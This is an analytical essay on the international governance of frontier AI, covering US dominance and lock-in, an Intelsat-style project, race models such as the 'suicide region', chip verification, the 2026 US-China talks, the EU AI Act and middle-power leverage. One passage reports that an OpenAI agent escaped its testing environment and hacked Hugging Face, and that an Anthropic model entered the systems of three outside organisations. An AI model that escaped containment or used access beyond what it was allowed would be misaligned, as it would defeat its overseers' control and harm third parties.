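History gives limited support to the idea that a dominant state will restrain itself. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and the United States would then give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. The United States never used its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but it meanwhile expanded its stockpile from about nine bombs to about 170.

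In 1946 American leaders could expect a Soviet bomb sooner or later. A dominant state that had disarmed every other state could not use the threat of a rival to justify developing dangerous technology, but it would still have other reasons to do so, including profit, new medicines and competition among its own companies. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a winner with a large enough lead takes every precaution, but only because the model assumes that the winner wants to avoid disaster and knows how.

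Errors are harder to correct when nobody can overrule the enforcer. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that its own inspectors later failed to find. France, Germany and Russia objected, and United Nations inspectors had asked for more time, but none of them could stop the invasion. The June order lasted only 18 days, partly because Anthropic could dispute it in public and government scientists could test the new filter. Free speech and independent experts within the dominant state can therefore help correct some of the errors that foreign rivals would otherwise check, provided the state preserves them.

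A mistake about values could last much longer. Lock-in means that one set of values or rulers becomes so secure that nobody can replace it. Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, soldiers refused orders or foreign armies invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove all these limits. An institution could store its goals as digital data, use many copies to correct any errors, and enforce the goals with AI systems that would not age or drift from them. They think such an institution could last for millions of years or more if no outside power could disrupt it. Even values that seem ordinary at the time could do harm if locked in. For example, slavery might still be legal if a government in 1800 had locked in its views.

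Even a decent leader may have worse successors. Suppose the pause lasts a century, power changes hands every four years, and each new leader has a 2 per cent chance of being someone who would make the arrangement permanent. The chance of getting at least one such leader is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 per cent. Supporters have suggested setting a date for AI development to resume. But a ruler with a monopoly of force could cancel it, so the date would protect people only if others could enforce it.

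A nuclear power that expects to lose its weapons has reason to sabotage the leader early, while it still can. Rivals could also resist without violence, and China's rare-earth controls are a mild example of how. The leader could reduce the danger by promising rivals their sovereignty and a share of the benefits, but a state strong enough to disarm them could also break that promise.

The risks of error, lock-in and resistance are strong reasons not to seek such dominance. They give a state that is already dominant a weaker reason to keep developing AI, because superintelligence controlled by one government would make lock-in even easier.

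### A project modelled on Intelsat

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested a compromise, an international AI project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat. Western governments and their allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States had the best technology and could have built the network alone, but it offered other countries part-ownership and votes because it wanted their money, ground stations and telephone traffic.

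The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others, or 73.5 per cent in all. The United States could therefore block any decision, because the other members together had only 39 per cent, but it couldn't pass an important one alone. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped any member's votes at 40 per cent. The United States had accepted a smaller role as its partners' use of the system grew.

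In an AI version, the United States would again have the largest vote. Its partners would include countries that control chokepoints, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project, which would end the race among their own companies. They would share the profits and access to the models. The partners could object to a mistaken order or a dangerous training run, and no single president would control the most powerful AI. The partners' leverage would also go beyond their votes, because the project would need their machines and chips.

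The comparison is limited because in 1964 nobody thought that a lead in satellites would let one country dominate the world, so the United States gave up little by sharing control. It would risk much more by sharing control of frontier AI, and a government that prefers to export American models and cut off access by letter has no obvious reason to offer this. Partners might also worry that the United States would withdraw and keep the data centres, since most of them would probably be on its territory.

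Intelsat also left out the Soviet Union, which set up a rival network called Intersputnik with its allies in 1971. The second set of satellites endangered nobody, but a second frontier AI project in China would compete with the first, and the members' ban on large training runs would not apply to it.

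## Governing through a bargain between two states

Neither an American-led project nor American export controls would bind China. Unless the United States can dominate China, the two countries can limit AI only by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union made several such agreements about weapons during the Cold War, with mixed results.

### Are two powers easier to manage than several?

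Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two great powers are less likely to fight a major war than several. Each knows who its main rival is and can't leave it to others to restrain that rival. Each also relies mostly on its own weapons, so allies matter less. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary and France backed Russia because each depended on its ally for its own security. By contrast, the United States was still the strongest country in the world after it lost China to communism in 1949. Waltz expected two rivals to have frequent crises, but thought the constant pressure would make them careful.

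In his 1979 book he extended the argument to common problems. He thought two very large states would have more reason and ability to manage them.

Karl Deutsch and David Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). If a state divides its attention equally among the other great powers, its one rival gets all of it in a two-power world, while each rival gets 25 per cent in a five-power world and 11 per cent in a ten-power world. They thought a quarrel turns into war only after it takes up a certain share of both sides' attention. They also expected slower arms races among many powers, because each can assume that a rival's new weapons are partly meant for somebody else. But they conceded that a multipolar world may not last, since great powers occasionally disappear and new ones may not replace them.

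The Cold War can't settle this argument. It is a single case, and both sides had nuclear weapons for most of it, which could explain the peace regardless of how many powers there were. The peace also held only between the superpowers. The wars in Korea and Vietnam, where they backed opposite sides, killed millions of people.

Waltz's point about small numbers applies well to controlling a technology. Two states need only one negotiation, and neither can blame a breach on other members. But a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan, can stop the whole process, because there is no third power to keep it going.

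Two rivals may also reject a deal that would benefit both, because each worries about the other's gain. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to one state and 14 to the other, and each subtracts 0.8 times its rival's gain from its own. The first state values the deal at 10 − 0.8 × 14, or −1.2, and refuses. If each subtracted all of its rival's gain, no deal could satisfy both. Snidal showed in 1991 that this problem is worst with two states. In a group of five where one rival gains 14 and everybody else gains 10, the first state's rivals gain 11 on average, so it values the deal at 10 − 0.8 × 11, or 1.2, and accepts.

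Preventing a disaster that would hurt both sides equally gives neither an advantage, which should make it easier to agree on. But a limit on AI would also affect who is ahead. American officials could worry that China would catch up during a pause, while Chinese officials could worry that the pause would make their second place permanent.

### What the superpowers agreed on

The Soviet Union had a similar worry in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The plan put inspections before disarmament, while the Soviets wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and work out inspections later. The plan would also have removed the veto from decisions about punishing violators, at a time when most members of the United Nations sided with Washington. Stalin was already building a bomb, and accepting the plan would have left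 his country without one while the Americans still knew how to make theirs.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. The agreement limited no weapons, but it was easier to reach than one that did, because both sides wanted to avoid a war by mistake and so had no reason to cheat.

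In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Washington wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil to check suspicious tremors, and Moscow offered two or three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, as both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

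They had more success in restricting other countries. In 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all but five countries would give up the right to nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) explains the treaty as collusion between the superpowers. Each wanted to keep the bomb from its rival's friends but had little reason to restrain its own unless the other did the same. By acting together, they could restrain both groups and preserve their own advantage.

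The United States and the Soviet Union also sometimes worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa. Moscow had no influence there, so it told Washington, which joined other Western governments in pressing South Africa to call off the test. South Africa complied, but went on to build six bombs in secret before giving them up. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Superpower pressure is part of the reason, though many governments either never wanted the bomb or felt safe under an ally's protection.

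In May 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their own arsenals. One treaty restricted missile defences, and a separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They limited launchers because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Both then fitted long-range missiles with several warheads each, and the total number of warheads on these missiles rose steeply.

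The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in April 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. By contrast, when the Soviet Union broke the missile defence treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, American satellites found it in 1983, before it was working.

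A secret training run, like a laboratory, is harder to detect than a radar. The balance of power in AI also looks more like that of 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, than that of 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles and could agree to a freeze without accepting inferiority. China has far less AI compute than the United States, but its models are only months behind, so its position is far better than the Soviet Union's was in 1946.

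### The problem of a third power

Later treaties added inspections and deep cuts. The last of them, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Either side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal extension, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century. Trump called it a bad deal and said he wanted a better one.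 Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, but such a promise gives neither side the right to inspect the other.

Trump also wants China in any new agreement. At the start of 2025, China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Chinese officials have said they would gladly join talks once the United States and Russia came down to China's level. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump spoke hopefully of a three-way meeting with Putin after meeting Xi in November 2026.

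Equal limits can satisfy two countries but may not satisfy three, if each fears that the other two will combine against it. If each wants at least as many warheads as its two rivals together, their stockpiles a, b and c must satisfy a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b. Adding these up gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is possible only if nobody has any warheads. A country can avoid this problem by settling for enough weapons to retaliate, however many the others have. In frontier AI, the United States and China don't yet have a third rival of this kind.

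### When would a pause serve both sides?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to argue that whether each is better off racing, whatever the other does, depends on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be. Many critics of an AI pause assume that racing is always the better choice.

Each state chooses once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and take every precaution. A state that races is more likely to win, but its AI then has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both sides. Winning without a catastrophe has a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C for each state. If the winner takes everything, losing without a catastrophe has a payoff of 0.

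Take two equally capable states and a low level of uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning to 82 per cent, for an expected payoff of

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6, so a state prefers to pause alongside its rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival is racing, pausing alone is better only if C is above 8.9. The table gives a state's expected payoff at two values of C.

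| Choices | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if both paused. When C is 5, each wants to do the same as the other, so either a race or a pause can last. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust", because each state will pause if it believes the other will. When C is above 8.9, both would pause even without trust.

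When one state is ahead, the weaker one is harder to satisfy. The next table applies the paper's formulas to different values of the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both can keep pausing if C is above | Both can keep racing if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

When the lead is largest and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. A smaller prize for winning or more uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier. When the two states are equal, doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

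This result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk. If racing gave the same advantage but a government put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, it would join a pause only if C were above about 38. It might well set C that high if it thought humanity could die out, but not if it imagined a repairable disaster. The model's "pause" is milder than a ban, because a state that pauses can still win by building superintelligence safely. If a moratorium stopped everyone for decades, the payoff of 0.5 would no longer apply.

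Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly American polls, open letters and government actions from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that President Trump later revoked. None of it shows what China's leaders believe. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

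### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and D the damage to each country if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the two countries can expect

- **The one that deploys:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
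- **The other:** −(1 − π)D

Both countries suffer the same expected damage, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. A country therefore goes first whenever V is above I ÷ π. But going first is better than nobody deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where countries deploy although they expect to be worse off than if nobody did.

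For example, if π is 0.85, I is 1 and D is 20, the region runs from 1.2 to 4.7. If the damage is ten times as large, the upper end rises to 36.5 but the lower end stays at 1.2, so the greater danger makes deployment a worse decision but no less likely.

This result depends on what each country expects of the other. If V is 3 in the example, deploying first is worth −1.45, letting the rival deploy is worth −3 and having nobody deploy is worth 0. A country that expects its rival to deploy will rush to deploy first, but a country that is confident its rival will wait should wait too. Tan says he models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Without that assumption, his countries face the same problem of trust as those of Roussel and colleagues, at least until V passes 4.7 and deploying first becomes worth more than having nobody deploy.

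The nuclear comparison depends on the same assumption. A superpower that held back from a first strike could expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it had to hold back. Tan argues that holding back on AGI does not protect a state in this way, because its rival's AGI could cause the same disaster. Holding back would protect it if the rival also held back.

Overconfidence makes the race worse. Suppose a country in the example thinks its own AGI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only an 80 per cent chance. Going first then seems to reduce expected damage by 0.05 × 20, or 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if AGI had no other value. Among people who trust themselves more than their rival, those who worry most about a disaster have the strongest reason to rush.

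Tan doubts that a limited AI accident would stop the race, whereas most experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected an accident to make governance more coherent. In his model, an accident that only makes people fear a larger D changes nothing. But an accident that frightens both governments could also convince each that the other will now wait, an effect his model leaves out.

He recommends making deployment more expensive and losing the race less painful. A country could post a large deposit and forfeit it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the whole incentive to rush, and he concedes that nobody could pay that much when D is the cost of global ruin. No court could collect it from a nuclear power either. Alternatively, the winner could share the benefits. In the example with D at 20, the country that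 comes second would have to receive about 43 per cent of AGI's value. As with a windfall clause between companies, it would have to trust the winner to pay.

### What each side would have to verify

An old American standard for arms control was that inspectors should detect a serious violation early enough for the other side to respond. The chance of detection doesn't have to be close to 100 per cent. Suppose two equal states in the model by Roussel and colleagues agree to pause, and return to an even race if one is caught cheating. When C is 1, a state that races secretly gets a utility of 0.57 if it succeeds and 0.28 if it is caught, compared with 0.50 if it keeps to the agreement. A 24 per cent chance of being caught is enough to make honesty the better choice. If the states don't fear a catastrophe at all, the chance has to be 72 per cent. Both figures are too low if the cheat keeps a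 lead after being caught, as a firm can in the model by Fudenberg and Koh.

Each side would need evidence that the other had declared nearly all its chips. If China has the equivalent of two million H100s, inspectors who accounted for 99 per cent of them would miss 20,000. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips together could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. The American stock is about seven times as large, so one per cent of it could complete the same run in about five hours. The count would also have to include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

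Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing, since the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. They would have to do this without copying the model or learning military secrets. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. A developer would hand over a record of its training, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Like the covers on warheads, this would let inspectors check compliance without seeing everything. But no rival states have used it, and each would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the chips.

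Verification can also make a race more dangerous near its end. Tan expects it to calm both sides while neither is close to deployment, because each can see that it has time to be careful. But when inspectors report that one country is nearly ready, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. He therefore wants to combine inspections with a promise to share the benefits.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

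In July 2026 the press reported that the United States and China planned official talks on AI, but the two countries are not yet arguing over inspections. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared it was losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). Their reaction shows how easily a country can mistake a rival's offer to cooperate for weakness.

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier He Lifeng agreed to create a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent wanted it to cover AI agents that escape control and dangerous non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that officials had held a first exchange during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue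 on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Both governments published nearly the same commitments, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The governments said they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

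The leaders disagreed in public about going further. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

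They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reports. The same day Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that tried to control the technology. A day later Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's is the only account of this agreement, which would extend the principle Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

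The two governments' announcements include no treaty and no limits on what anyone may build, and most of the details are missing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) describe the gaps in the plan for the incident channel.

| Commitment | Who announced it | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|
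| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments | What it should produce |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Who staffs it, which incidents count, what follows an alert |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | What they are |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent | What counts as major, how anyone would check |

It is also unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November. The governments had not announced a separate date for it, and the accounts from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the two leaders.

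A rule requiring humans to make military decisions would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved what a computer suggested. The rule might survive anyway, because generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. That makes cheating less tempting than it would be with a limit on AI training, at least until armies start losing battles because they wait for a human to decide.

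On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. This makes it harder for China to win a race, but by the reasoning of Roussel and colleagues it also gives China less reason to accept a pause, because a weaker rival has more to gain by cutting corners. Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne, that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That view is close to the belief that speeds up the race in Tan's model.

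The incident channel is the easiest part to improve. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, so each knew what it had to report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they could agree on a similar list of AI incidents to report without slowing either country's AI development.

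## Governing with many powers

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up will link only their two governments, but an AI system that escapes control could do damage in Brazil or Belgium. Both powers also still rely on other countries for part of what they need to make chips. Other states can influence the rules by setting conditions for access to a large market, withholding something the two powers need, or acting together.

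### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the phrase "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to regulate companies far beyond its borders without negotiating with any foreign government. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. Foreign governments sometimes then copy the rules. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford named five conditions:

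1. The market is too large for companies to give up.
2. The regulator has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses stricter rules than other governments do.
4. Companies can't escape the rules by moving. Consumers stay where they are, so rules on consumer goods meet this condition better than rules on investors, who can take their money elsewhere.
5. Companies can't cheaply treat one market differently from the rest.

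The fifth condition explains why Apple responded differently to two EU laws. After the EU required a standard charging socket, Apple put one on new iPhones worldwide, because making two designs would have cost more. When another EU law forced it to allow rival app stores, Apple needed to change only its software, so at first it allowed them only in the EU.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is stricter than most countries' rules. Developers must document their general-purpose models. If a model could pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, they must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't forbid models above that threshold, although their training compute is at least ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

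The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it can also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

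An early test came that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests*), after finding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In late November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

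Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agent did its damage during a test. A company that sells to Europeans falls under the Act, but it can do the most dangerous stage of its work in California.

The EU's enforcement capacity is also doubtful. Chatham House puts the money allocated to implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to amendments known as the Digital Omnibus (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but didn't delay the rules for frontier models.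 One reason for the postponement was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The legal scholar Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only gave the EU more time.

### Which European rules would spread?

Scholars disagree most about the fifth condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. One side argues that AI differs from data protection. When the EU tightened its data-protection law, companies had to rebuild their databases and consent systems and had little reason to keep a weaker version for other customers. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans.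 The other side argues that most of the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers apply to the model itself, and that training a separate model for each market would be very expensive.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of rule. Suppose a developer earns 20 from Europe, and obeying a European rule there would cost it 3. It can follow the rule worldwide, offer a separate version in Europe, or leave Europe.

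| Rule | Extra cost of obeying it worldwide | Extra cost of a separate European version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More paperwork | 4 | 1 | Obey only in Europe |
| Safety training built into the model | 4 | 10 | Obey worldwide |
| A cap on the model's abilities | 50 | 10 | Sell Europeans a weaker model |
| The same cap, when a second model is costly | 50 | 25 | Leave Europe |

Obeying the cap worldwide would cost the developer 50 because it would fall behind its rivals. The Brussels effect can therefore spread a safety measure that is built into the model and costs developers little, but it can't by itself stop a race.

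Most large developers signed the EU's code of practice, though Meta refused. But Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI" and that governments which might have copied the EU have turned away from strict rules or towards deals with the United States or China. South Korea is a partial exception. Its law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to manage those models' risks.

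### Withholding machines and chips

Four places supply parts of the chip industry that the United States can't quickly replace. The delays in the table are rough guesses.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When American AI companies would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Chip-printing machines, and repairs to those already installed | Years for new machines, months for repairs |
| Taiwan | Finished AI chips | Months |
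| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers, specialised tools | Months, as stocks run out |
| South Korea | About four-fifths of the fast memory that AI chips need | Months |

If the supply of new chips were cut off, the chips already in American data centres would keep running. But the world's stock of AI compute has recently more than doubled each year, so after a year without new chips the United States would have less than half the compute it would otherwise have had.

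The suppliers would also suffer. About 70 per cent of TSMC's sales in 2024 were to North American customers, and Taiwan relies on American support against a Chinese attack. Japan and South Korea host American troops. ASML's machines need a light source that the company makes in San Diego, so the American government could stop ASML's production almost as easily as the Dutch government could stop its exports.

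Such pressure can backfire quickly, as it did in two recent cases. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. In 2019 Japan restricted sales of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies found other suppliers or made their own, and Japanese producers never fully recovered the business they lost.

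Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has discussed using such threats for a much larger purpose, to help a group of middle powers build its own frontier AI company. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (Reed, 2026), he said the group could pay for the company as it would for a warplane, without expecting a profit. He expected the United States to respond with tariffs, cuts in intelligence sharing, and limits on Nvidia chips and American coding tools. The group would therefore have to threaten to slow or divert supplies such as ASML's machines until the project was established. If the project succeeded, it would also add another competitor to the AI race.

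The countries that supply the chip industry could more easily shape a rule that Washington already wanted. Enforcing a limit on AI training depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards, so inspectors would need help from companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Their governments could offer that help in return for a say in the rule. They have less leverage with Beijing, because they have already stopped selling China many of the products it wants most.

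### Four worlds for middle powers

How useful this leverage is depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues described four possible worlds, based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. For Chokepoint World, they recommend that some countries take a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. The table's strategies for the other three worlds are inferred from the two variables.

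| World | Progress | Gap | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate secure access and use the time to develop alternatives |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rebuild the economy and public services around cheap models, quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Spread cheap models through existing industries |

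Winter-Levy and his colleagues acknowledge that the variables aren't independent. If progress comes mainly from enormous amounts of compute, it will probably be fast and also widen the gap. They advise governments to look for chokepoints in almost any case, because chokepoints are most valuable in the scenarios where middle powers have the most to lose. But a chokepoint takes a long time to build. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and is still benefiting.

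By late 2026 AI progress was fast, and the best Chinese models, many of them open, were four to nine months behind the best American ones. This is closest to the Transform or Die scenario, with some movement towards Chokepoint World as American models pull ahead. A country planning for Transform or Die might spend its money on training civil servants and connecting hospitals, and then be unable to get the models it needs if Chokepoint World arrives.

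All four strategies seek access to AI and its profits, and this goal can conflict with making AI safe. Chatham House observes that middle powers are already less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access. A government that has just persuaded an American company to build a data centre is unlikely to threaten to recall that company's models.

### Coalitions that change with the issue

Canada wants to reduce this dependence by working with different partners on different problems. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, called this "variable geometry" at Davos in January 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes how his government applies it to AI. The government now builds computing capacity under Canadian control, legislates against specific harms and joins coalitions on particular issues. In 2022 Canada had proposed a comprehensive AI law closer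 to the European model, but critics found it vague and it lapsed in January 2025.

Canadian-owned compute is harder for a foreign government to cut off, but it is smaller in scale and probably more expensive than compute rented from American companies. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing. Critics of the government's June 2026 strategy say it is largely voluntary and puts nobody in charge of coordinating national security.

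According to Uuk, Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament has urged the EU to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board monitors risks to the financial system and recommends standards, but it can't compel any country to adopt them. An AI board built the same way could spread good practice among willing governments, but it couldn't stop a training run.

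Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that a group acting together could preserve a real choice of technology. It advises the group to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where dependence on a single foreign supplier is most dangerous. The group would be large enough, since in 2023 the EU, Japan, India, Britain, Canada and South Korea together had a GDP about a fifth larger than that of the United States.

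Holding such a group together is harder. Suppose six states bargain with Washington and each stands to gain 5, so meeting their demands would cost Washington 30. Washington could instead offer 8 to any state that leaves. If the coalition needs all six members, Washington can break it for 8. If it can still work with four, Washington has to buy off three, which costs 24. Breaking the coalition costs more than meeting its demands only if it can work with three, because Washington then has to buy off four, which costs 32. Canada's flexible coalitions have an advantage because they don't depend on everyone taking part.

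The United States is already recruiting some of the same states. Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the success of middle-power cooperation depends on common aims, resources and support at home. Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse.

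### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

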